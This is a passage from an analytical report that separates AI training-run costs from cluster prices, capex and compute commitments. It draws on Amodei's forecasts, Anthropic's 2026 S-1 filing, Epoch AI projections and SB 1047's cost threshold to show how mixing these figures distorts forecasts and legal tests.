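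The headlines removed this uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* said "$100 billion models coming", without the "10 or" and without the "if". The headline was about models, but the article judged the forecast by evidence of what clusters cost. It cited a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for Nvidia's B200 chip as a sign that the billion-dollar estimate was on track. It added that Elon Musk wanted to buy 300,000 of them, which would cost $9 billion to $12 billion at that price. It also mentioned the $100 billion data center that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning.

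ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* also gives $100 billion as the cost of training a model, but its opening changes the date of Amodei's forecast from 2025 to 2027 to "over the next decade". A later paragraph gives the correct years.

### From models to clusters

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei answered a question about the expense of building bigger and bigger data centers, and in less than a minute he moved from companies to models to clusters. He guessed that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, within a factor of three, and added that "those are the models that exist now or are being trained now". He expected a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. By 2027, he said, companies would have ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters".

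Two publications interpreted the answer differently. The trade publication DCD took all of it to be about data center growth, and reported that $100 billion data centers were on the horizon. Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* took only the 2027 figure to be about clusters. It took the earlier figures to be about training runs, with each run costing around $1 billion at the time, a few billion the next year, and possibly more than $10 billion for a single model in 2026.

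The second reading is closer to Amodei's wording, but it makes the forecast odd. A three-month run that costs $10 billion needs a cluster worth about $90 billion if the $10 billion is a rental cost, or $160 billion if it is an amortized cost. Companies would then have needed clusters worth roughly $100 billion or more in 2026, and would have been hoping to build clusters at about the same price a year later. If every figure is instead a cluster price, the sums rise steadily from $1 billion to a few billion, to more than $10 billion, and then to $100 billion.

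The starting figure also fits the price of a cluster better than the cost of a training run. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its newest release at the time of the interview, for a few tens of millions of dollars. That is at most a tenth of $1 billion, so training runs for "the models that exist now" can't have cost that much, though the hardware used for them could have. At $40,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 25,000 chips, and $3 billion, the top of Amodei's range, buys 75,000.

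So DCD's reading is probably right, but its wording is off, because Amodei said "clusters" and the price of a cluster need not include the building. If his whole answer is about cluster prices, his figure for the present rose from $100 million in June to $1 billion in November partly because he had changed what he was counting.

### From clusters to yearly purchases

The change wasn't permanent. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled measuring AI's progress when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecasting that it would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, "which now we're getting to". The low end of this series must be a run cost, since $1,000 would not have bought a cluster. It is unclear whether "which" refers to the $10 billion or to the whole series.

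He also used the same numbers in a simplified set of company accounts, which Dubach reproduces in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. The company trains a $100 million model in 2023, a $1 billion model in 2024 and a $10 billion model in 2025, and each model earns twice its cost in the year after its training. The company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second ($200 million of revenue minus $1 billion) and $8 billion in the third. In this example, the company charges each model's full cost to a single year, as it might with rent or salaries. The owner of a cluster would spread the purchase price over several years, so the figures can't be cluster prices. They could be run costs, or development costs if the example is meant to cover everything the company spends on training.

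Amodei discussed much larger sums on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He considered how much computing Anthropic would have to reserve if its revenue, then about $10 billion a year, kept growing tenfold annually. Annual revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He first put the matching purchase of computing at $5 trillion, or "$1 trillion a year for five years", and in the next sentence at $1 trillion. In the terms used for company spending, the $5 trillion is a compute commitment and the $1 trillion is one year's compute expense. He gave both figures to explain why Anthropic would not buy that much computing.

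Amodei's figure is a yearly cost of computing, not the price of a cluster. He put it at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, or $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. By Epoch AI's figures, building a typical one-gigawatt site and running it for five years costs $42.5 billion. The difference would have to cover the owner's financing and profit, so Amodei's figure looks like a customer's yearly rent.

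*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) correctly presents the remarks as being about company spending. It contrasts Anthropic's plans with the hundreds of billions that cloud companies commit to capital expenditure each year, though some of that money buys chips that Anthropic rents.

In the same interview, Amodei still separated the cost of training one model from a company's yearly computing bill. In one invented example, a company had spent $1 billion to train last year's model and was spending $10 billion to train the next. In another, a company paid $100 billion a year for computing and used half of it for training. He called the numbers stylized. His $10 billion model of 2023, his $100 billion clusters of 2024 and his $1 trillion of 2026 each measure something different, so they do not show one cost rising a hundredfold.

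### Aschenbrenner's table, Stargate and Cisco

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the price of clusters in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, chapter IIIa of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His table of future training clusters reaches hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028 and a trillion around 2030, when the cluster would have 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's and draw 100 gigawatts.

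GPT-4's costs support the label, since they make a trillion dollars a plausible price for the cluster but far too much for the training run. Hardware with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's $800 million cluster would have cost $8 trillion at 2022 prices. If performance per dollar improves by 38% a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the price falls to about $600 billion by 2030. The same calculation for GPT-4's $40 million training run gives only $30 billion.

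The power figure is harder to reconcile with the price. A trillion dollars for 100 gigawatts is $10 billion per gigawatt, but Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking alone cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so leaving out buildings can't explain the gap. Either the cluster would cost much more than a trillion dollars or it would need much less than 100 gigawatts.

Some readers have summarized Aschenbrenner as predicting trillion-dollar training runs, although his chapter's title refers to a cluster. A three-month run at that price would need a $16 trillion cluster. He did forecast spending of more than a trillion dollars, but the "many trillions" in the chapter's opening cover chips, data centers and power across the whole industry.

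Even "a $100 billion cluster" needs defining. *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, a prediction-market question based on Aschenbrenner's forecast, counts computers, buildings, cooling and networking, but not the power plant. The computers must be linked and training one model. The question also subtracts depreciation, so the sum is the cluster's current value, not what its owner paid. If the owner bought the hardware steadily over two years while its price fell 26%, as in the calculation for Deutsche Bank's cluster, the owner would have to spend about $120 billion, including buildings, to reach $100 billion.

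The $100 billion figure for Stargate, a plan the press attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024, is the price of a site. Meyer calls Stargate a "$100 billion data center project", and Tom's Hardware calls it a data center. DCD connects OpenAI's hopes for a $100 billion data center with a document OpenAI gave the White House, which describes a five-gigawatt site with two million graphics processors. That comes to $50,000 per processor, somewhat more than the $40,000 in the earlier example for a chip with its share of servers and network. That price is reasonable for a site with buildings, at least with 2024 chips. At today's $38 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion.

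Nothing in these reports indicates that the $100 billion was a training cost. They also don't establish how firm the plan was. An OpenAI source told DCD that five gigawatts was only "illustrative of the level of scale", and Microsoft disputed the report that it was considering the project. OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for several sites, including Abilene and New Mexico, so a later "Stargate" figure may cover more than one data center.

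Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, gave a figure for a model in August 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a brief Chinese report, he said that training one frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, that a developer needs $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to earn this back, and that a newer model replaces the old one within months. He is unlikely to have meant the price of a cluster, because the hardware at Colossus 2 alone had cost about $24.6 billion by June, and a cluster is still useful after one of its models becomes obsolete.

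The revenue figure suggests that the $3 billion to $5 billion training cost leaves out a good deal of development spending. Amodei assumed that AI companies keep more than half of their revenue after paying to run their models. If they keep half, $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue leaves $10 billion to $15 billion, about three times the stated training cost. The rest could pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, which would make the $3 billion to $5 billion a run cost. If the stated cost includes all of those, the developer would be keeping only about 16% of its revenue. The first explanation is more plausible, but a paraphrase in another language is weak evidence, so the figure is best classed as either run cost or development cost.

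The Chinese report also mixes up its own sums. Its headline uses only the top of the range, $5 billion. Its last sentence describes tens of billions as the investment in a model that lasts a few months, but that was the revenue needed to recover the investment.

### A forecast that names its sum

Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is much easier to interpret. It projects training clusters that cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much computation.

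The forecast's price of $100 billion and its computation of 10²⁹ FLOP are consistent if the price is for the cluster. A run of that size would be 200 times as large as Grok 4's, which cost $500 million, so it would cost $100 billion at the same price per operation. But five years of progress at 38% to 49% a year would make computation five to seven times cheaper, reducing the cost of the run to between $14 billion and $20 billion. That is 14% to 20% of the price of a $100 billion cluster, about the share that a six-month run uses up if the hardware lasts three years.

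The report's summary is less precise than its forecast. It says that frontier models in 2030 will require "investments of hundreds of billions of dollars", which readers could easily mistake for the cost of a single model.

An earlier projection from the same organization is also easy to confuse with this one. Meyer's 2024 article includes an Epoch AI chart of the "hardware cost involved in training the most expensive AI models", whose central line reaches $140 billion in 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the projection a naive extrapolation and said that training costs were roughly tripling each year. Tripling the $40 million cost of GPT-4's training run every year from 2023 gives $87 billion in 2030, while tripling the $800 million cost of its cluster gives $1.7 trillion. The $140 billion is therefore almost certainly the cost of a run, despite the words "hardware cost".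 The two forecasts give similar dollar figures, but the older one implies a cluster roughly ten times as expensive.

### Cluster price as shorthand for scale

Read charitably, the looser statements use price as shorthand for scale and aren't meant to specify which expense the figure covers. Someone who says "a $100 billion model" may mean a model from the generation that needs $100 billion clusters, much as people in the industry refer to a data center by its gigawatts.

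Amodei's answer in November 2024 supports this. He spoke of companies operating at a "scale", allowed for a factor of three either way, and said that if $100 billion was "still not enough scale", developers would need either more scale or better methods. His June 2024 remarks may fit this reading too, since he introduced them with "if we continue to increase the scale".

His other statements don't fit this reading. In April 2024 he calculated the cost from the number of chips and hours, at rental prices. The starting figure of $100 million, which he used from 2023 until mid-2024, is an eighth of the price of GPT-4's hardware. In his simplified accounts, a company subtracts the sum from one year's revenue, which makes it a cost of training and not a measure of size. If he was using a dollar figure as shorthand for scale in these cases, that figure was the cost of the training run.

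Whether Amodei meant runs or clusters hardly matters for his main argument, that models would become far more capable as developers spent 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much on them. The multiples are the same either way, provided one counts the same thing throughout and runs don't change much in length. The difference matters more for who can afford to compete, which both Klein and Tangen wanted to know. Tangen pointed out that Anthropic didn't have the money for a $10 billion model, and Amodei replied that it had raised a little over $8 billion. That was most of what Anthropic needed if the $10 billion was rent for a single run or the price of a cluster, but the company would have needed $160 billion if the figure was the amortized cost of a three-month run on a cluster it had to buy.

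## What company accounts can and cannot show

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than the roughly $8 billion the company had raised by mid-2024.

The figure comes from Anthropic's Form S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The filing covers capex, compute expense and commitments, which differ greatly in size. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives the capex for the same six months as $482 million. Compute expense was more than eighteen times that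 amount. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that commitments came to $895.4 billion by the first amendment, a hundred times the half-year's compute expense.

### Three sums for one company

Anthropic's capex is small because it rents most of its computing from other companies, which buy the chips. A ranking of AI developers by capex would therefore understate how much computing Anthropic uses. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic expects more of its infrastructure investment to take the form of capex and leases, so its capex could jump even if its training runs stayed the same size.

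Compute expense is closer to training cost, since it covers computing that suppliers have already delivered, but it still covers much more than any single run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute expense at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. In the third quarter it was $9.86 billion. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) traces the growth from $433 million in all of 2023 and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

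Spending commitments are even less closely tied to training costs, because much of the money is for models Anthropic has not yet designed, and a lease adds nothing to expenses until it starts.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year had little to do with computing. EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes. The operating loss was $693 million.

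### Why the reported commitments differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including the chips that Anthropic leases directly.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down the same $750 billion using press accounts of a draft. About $450 billion is for cloud contracts lasting seven to ten years, including up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips. More than $160 billion is for leasing Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Deals still under negotiation could add up to $150 billion.

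Forlini reaches $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of computing for 2028 to 2031. The article's date for the $417 billion, December 31, 2025, can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's purchase commitments on that day at $54.6 billion and its leases not yet started at about $50.2 billion. Anthropic probably signed the deals later.

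By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases not yet started to $321.4 billion. Agreements after June added about $245 billion. Together these come to $832 billion, close to the "roughly $800 billion" given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so the sum may count some contracts twice. Anthropic left the overall total blank in the October version of the filing, so that version can't be used to check the sum.

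The amendments did give a total, which was $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion in the November 10 version, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Reported total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals, plus TPU computing for 2028–2031 |
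| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts, chip leases and deals under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments, without a breakdown |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | Signed commitments, without the TPU computing for 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

A larger total can leave out spending that a smaller one includes. Forlini's total includes the TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which is probably what Parekh's draft described as still under negotiation. Anthropic left it out of the table behind the $895.4 billion total. Adding it would bring that total to between $1.02 trillion and $1.05 trillion, so a headline of "over $1 trillion" would also be defensible.

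A spending total is also hard to interpret without its dates. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. That works out to about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year afterward. The average over the whole period is $47 billion a year, which is far from either rate.

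Totals for individual contracts are also hard to compare, because the contracts run for different lengths of time. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110.0 billion over ten years, or at least $11 billion a year on average. It may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion under deals that run only through 2029. If it spent that full amount evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2029, it would pay about $33 billion a year.

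Some of the money will never buy computing. Anthropic's leases of equipment from Broadcom last five years, but Global Data Center Hub found that some power and data center arrangements last twenty years, which spans several generations of chips.

Some of the obligations are also firmer than others. Google and Amazon can claim the difference if Anthropic spends less than its minimum, according to Sean, while Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The firm minimums for these three suppliers total $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion.

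Commitments are the right figure for judging whether Anthropic could go bankrupt. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $100 billion over the twelve months covered by the near-term commitments. Those commitments amount to at most 70% of that, so the company would have to find more computing quickly or grow more slowly.

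### One cluster on several sets of books

Anthropic rents Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, so the same cluster can appear both as SpaceX's capital expenditure and as Anthropic's commitment. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's share prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two clusters through May 2029. That comes to $45 billion over three years. The two clusters are probably Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of both.

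By June 2026 those two sites had cost about $46 billion, including buildings. Adding that to Anthropic's three years of rent, about $45 billion, gives $91 billion but counts much of the same spending twice, because SpaceX uses the rent to recover what it paid for the sites, along with its running costs and any profit. The two sums are close partly by chance, since Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other users. Later deals raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and whatever SpaceX buys to fulfill them will also be counted twice in such a total.

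We can see where each sum goes by returning to the hypothetical $10 billion cluster, which a developer rents for four years at $2 per chip per hour.

| Event | Owner's accounts | Tenant's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The two sign the contract | $17.5 billion of backlog | $17.5 billion commitment |
| The owner buys the cluster | $10 billion of capex | Nothing |
| Each year of use | $4.4 billion of revenue, $2.5 billion of depreciation | $4.4 billion of compute expense |

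Backlog is what customers have agreed to pay for services they have not yet received. Amazon's cloud division reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals 19% of it. The same money can therefore be reported as Amazon's backlog, as Anthropic's commitments and, once Amazon has bought the chips, as capex.

To avoid counting the same spending more than once, a forecaster has to add up either owners' capex, which measures construction, or developers' compute expense, which measures what they paid for computing. Combining the two doesn't work even for a single year, because the rent developers pay in 2028 may repay owners for chips bought in 2025.

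Some clusters have more than one owner and more than one tenant. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company created for the purpose, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites for the same programme. They rent the space to Fluidstack, a data center operator, which leases it to Anthropic. Fluidstack and Anthropic therefore both owe rent on the same building.

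Broadcom and Google have also promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion. Counting Broadcom's guarantee as AI spending would add money that nobody expects to pay, on top of the cost of racks that already appear in two companies' accounts.

This deal can also lead to an undercount. The racks and buildings belong to companies outside the usual list of big technology firms, so adding up only the big firms' capex misses nearly $50 billion of borrowing for construction and chips.

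### The $800 billion of capex

Totals of company spending usually cover Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Sina reports that Deutsche Bank expected their combined capex to approach $800 billion in 2026 and thought it might exceed $1 trillion a year around 2030. The 2026 total may not cover exactly one calendar year, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

Most of this money buys computing for later years. A chip installed at a random point in 2026 runs for half of that year on average. If it lasts four years, an eighth of its price goes toward computing in 2026. So even if the companies had spent all $800 billion on chips and started using each one immediately, only about $100 billion of that would have gone toward 2026's computing. The true figure is lower because some of the money went on buildings, which last longer, and on sites that had not yet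 opened.

Much of the rest of the spending is unrelated to training frontier models. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Alphabet and Meta need servers for search, video and advertising. The cloud businesses rent computing to companies of every kind, and customers who use it for AI are often running finished models.

Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, and the year will come to almost $29 billion if the fourth quarter merely matches the third. With the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend, the two leading independent developers would have a combined computing bill of just under $80 billion, equal to a tenth of the five companies' capex. This isn't the share of the capex that goes to them, because their bills include rent on chips bought in earlier years and some of the money goes to owners outside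 the five, such as SpaceX. But the comparison does show that $800 billion a year is far more than the cost of training frontier models.

Capex is most misleading for companies that train on their own hardware. Alphabet doesn't publish the computing cost of its Gemini models, so an outsider sees capex and depreciation for the whole company, with Gemini's share not separated out. Anthropic rents its hardware, so its computing bill is easier to interpret.

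### The upper limit that accounts do provide

Company accounts can establish a maximum for training costs, because a developer's training runs in a given period can't have cost it more than its total compute expense for that period.

This limit can be used to test a forecast. Amodei had suggested that $10 billion models might appear in 2025. Anthropic's compute expense for all of that year was $7.3 billion, according to Parekh, so if "a $10 billion model" meant one whose training run cost that much, Anthropic did not train one in 2025. This conclusion doesn't depend on chip prices, useful lives or the number of chips in any cluster. It applies only to Anthropic, and it would not follow if the $10 billion was the price of a cluster.

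Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, which is the most it could have spent on computing for research and training. Subtracting the cost of serving customers lowers that maximum. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the bill went on serving customers. Kahn gives Anthropic's cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sold, as $2.4 billion. If all of that was computing, it was 27% of the bill, and about $6.5 billion remained for everything else, mainly research and training. The split was almost the same at OpenAI in 2024.

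Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, but that can't be right, because the company's entire compute expense was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely the total cost of research, including salaries. That would fit the rest of the accounts. Revenue plus the operating loss implies total operating costs of about $17 billion. Subtracting $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for direct costs leaves nearly $5 billion for sales, administration and other expenses.

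Estimating how much of Anthropic's $6.5 billion of research computing went to final runs requires evidence from other companies. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of research computing. The same shares would mean Anthropic spent $600 million to $1.5 billion on final runs in the half-year, across all the models it trained. Anthropic may well differ from all three, so this range is much less certain than the $8.9 billion maximum.

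The maximum has to cover every month of training. If Anthropic trained a model from November 2025 to February 2026, the cost is split between its 2025 and 2026 accounts, and a maximum based only on the year of release will be too low.

The reported expense also measures what the developer paid, which may differ from what the hardware cost its owner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, as Forlini notes. If one of them charged Anthropic less than the market price to support that investment, the expense would understate the resources used in a run. Nothing in the reported figures suggests such a discount, but the accounts alone couldn't rule one out.

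The cluster a company uses can also cost more than the company's compute expense. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had cost an estimated $39.3 billion by October 2026, more than Anthropic's compute expense for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 combined.

A tighter limit would require developers to publish what they use their computing for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this, listing the allocation of computing as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. A useful breakdown for estimating the cost of a run would separate final runs from experiments, because both count as research and companies have no reason to distinguish them in their accounts.

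## What a mix-up does to forecasts and legal thresholds

If costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs, the first run with an amortized cost of $100 billion would come in early 2032. The first cluster with $100 billion of hardware would come in the fall of 2028. Both projections start from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and differ only in the starting cost, which is $40 million for the run and $800 million for the hardware. Confusing the two costs in a forecast of "a $100 billion training run" would shift the date by more than three years.

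### How far a date moves

When both sums grow by the same factor each year, the size of the error depends on two numbers:

shift in years = log(ratio between the two sums) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A tenfold mix-up moves a date by 2.6 years, which is the logarithm of 10 (1) divided by the logarithm of 2.4 (0.38). A twentyfold mix-up, as with GPT-4, moves it by 1.30 ÷ 0.38, or 3.4 years. The table adds two smaller mix-ups and two growth rates from earlier, 1.9 for the hardware cost of leading clusters and 3.5 from Epoch AI's dashboard.

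| Sums confused | Ratio | Shift at 1.9 times a year | At 2.4 | At 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cost and amortized run cost | 2 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| All R&D computing and final runs | 5 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Cluster price and cost of a four-month run | 10 | 3.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Cluster price and run cost, as for GPT-4 | 20 | 4.7 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |

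A mix-up can also cause someone to score a forecast wrongly. In April 2024, Amodei expected training to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, counting the cost of a run as chips multiplied by hours. Someone who compared the $10 billion with cluster prices would mark the forecast as fulfilled by April 2026, when Colossus 2 had cost $18.6 billion including its buildings. But if run costs grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year from Grok 4's $500 million, they will reach $10 billion between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

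But differences in what forecasts count don't explain every gap between them. An older projection by Epoch AI had the computing cost of the most expensive training run passing $233 billion in 2040, an amount equal to about 1% of American GDP in 2021. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full report behind the forecast of $100 billion clusters, projects that clusters will cost about $200 billion by 2030 and describes that as close to 1% of GDP. Both forecasts reach about 1% of GDP, but ten years apart. Switching from runs to clusters explains about three of those years, and the rest has to come from different starting points and growth rates.

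### Ten times the computing power

A dollar forecast also implies an amount of computation:

FLOP of a run = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × length of the run in seconds

Deutsche Bank's figures for current hardware imply that each chip costs $115,000, including power equipment, and performs 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that price, a $100 billion cluster has about 870,000 chips. In four months, or 10.5 million seconds, those chips perform 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure for a cluster of that price.

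A four-month run uses up about a tenth of a cluster's price if the hardware lasts 40 months. A run that costs $100 billion therefore needs a cluster of about $1 trillion, with 8.7 million chips, and performs 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Both results assume that the run uses every chip, that it trains with four-bit numbers at 35% of the chips' peak speed, and that a $1 trillion cluster costs the same per chip as a $100 billion one. The last assumption is the shakiest, since an order for 8.7 million chips would probably raise their price.

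The length of the run affects the two readings differently. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. Halving the run to that length halves the compute the $100 billion cluster can supply, to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A $100 billion run still uses 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because that sum buys a fixed number of chip-hours and a shorter run just needs a larger cluster ($2 trillion in this case). With two-month runs, confusing the two readings therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 20.

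Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁹ FLOP can be reached without four-bit training. Eight-bit numbers would halve the computation again, but four years of progress at 38% to 49% a year would make each dollar of hardware 3.6 to 4.9 times as productive. A two-month run on a $100 billion cluster bought in 2030 would then perform 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In its study of whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI separately estimated 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for sites of one to five gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion pays for 2.6 gigawatts, which is within the range of site sizes. The FLOP range is wide partly because the study allowed for runs of two to nine months.

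A tenfold error in cost leads to a smaller error in forecasts of progress or dates. *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the computation of those of 2025, and compares this jump to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A reader who mistakes the cluster price for the run cost would expect an increase of at least 10,000 times, which is a third more progress on a logarithmic scale. Training computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year, so a reader who overestimates it tenfold would expect a computing milestone only 1.4 to 1.7 years too early.

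### What a developer can afford

Comparing the full price of a $100 billion, 2.6-gigawatt AI data center with one year's revenue overstates the yearly burden about four and a half times, because the owner has to recover only part of the price each year. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the full price would equal almost a year and a half of revenue. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a large AI data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, for a site that an American cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers. At that rate, the 2.6-gigawatt site would cost about $22 billion a year, or about a third of Anthropic's revenue.

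Epoch AI makes this comparison in the summary of its 2030 forecast, arguing that if developers' revenues keep growing, they will "match the $100B+ investments" that frontier training will need. This test of affordability is stricter than necessary, because a developer whose yearly revenue equaled the price of its cluster would spend only about 22% of that revenue on owning and running the cluster. The test would be right for a company that had no other expenses and had to buy the cluster out of a single year's revenue.

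According to the full report, the amortized cost of developing an individual model in 2030 would be billions of dollars. That is compatible with a $200 billion cluster, because a two-month run would use up about $8 billion of the cluster's value if the hardware lasts four years. The report also projects revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a run would cost a few percent of a year's revenue, while the cluster might cost all of it.

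The opposite error is to compare a run's amortized cost with the cash a company has. Anthropic's $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments would buy one $100 billion cluster, with about $32 billion left over. The cluster could do ten four-month runs, one after another, before it wore out, so the amortized cost is $10 billion per run. Someone who divided Anthropic's cash by that cost would wrongly conclude that it covers thirteen runs. The same method would give a company with $20 billion enough for two runs, though it could not buy the hardware for even one.

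### Why growth rates hold up better

If a cluster always costs ten times as much as a training run on it, both costs grow at the same rate and form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. A reader who mistakes one for the other gets every cost wrong by a factor of ten but still gets the growth rate right.

In practice the ratio falls as runs get longer. Cottier and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the growth in amortized cost by 1.2, the yearly growth factor for run length. By that calculation cluster prices grew 2.0 times a year, but their direct estimates of purchase prices grew 2.5 times a year. They attribute the gap to the different models in each dataset. If runs have now stopped getting longer, as *AI in 2030* suggests, run length should no longer make amortized cost and cluster prices grow at different rates.

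Growth rates lose their protection when a series changes its count partway through:

apparent growth = real growth × (ratio between the sums)^(1 ÷ years covered)

Going from the $100 million training cost that Amodei described for models in mid-2024 to the $100 billion clusters he expected in 2027 gives a thousandfold rise in three years, or tenfold a year. If a cluster costs ten times as much as a training run, the 2027 run would cost $10 billion, and training costs would actually grow 4.6 times a year. Switching from run cost to cluster price therefore multiplies apparent annual growth by 2.2. Over ten years, it would multiply annual growth by only 1.26, so the distortion is greater over short periods.

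### Dollar tests in California and New York

A law that applies above a certain training cost has to define that cost, or developers will choose the count that exempts them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined it fairly carefully. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the same test.

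This is a rental cost, and it applied even to developers that owned their chips. It suited the bill because the safety duties began before training. A developer can look up cloud prices on the day it starts training, whereas an amortized cost depends on how long the chips are assumed to stay useful. The developer would still have had to predict how much computing the run would take.

The bill treated clusters separately and defined them by speed, at 10²⁰ operations per second or more. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak, or $4 billion of hardware at $40,000 per chip, so the $100 million could not reasonably be read as the price of such a cluster.

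Grok 4's figures show how the bill's two tests for a covered model would have worked together. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Grok 4's efficiency takes about 49 million H100-hours. At the $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI used, the run would cost $93 million to $108 million, a range that straddles the threshold. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, it would cost $135 million. The bill could have exempted a run that started when chips were cheap to rent and covered an identical one that started during a shortage.

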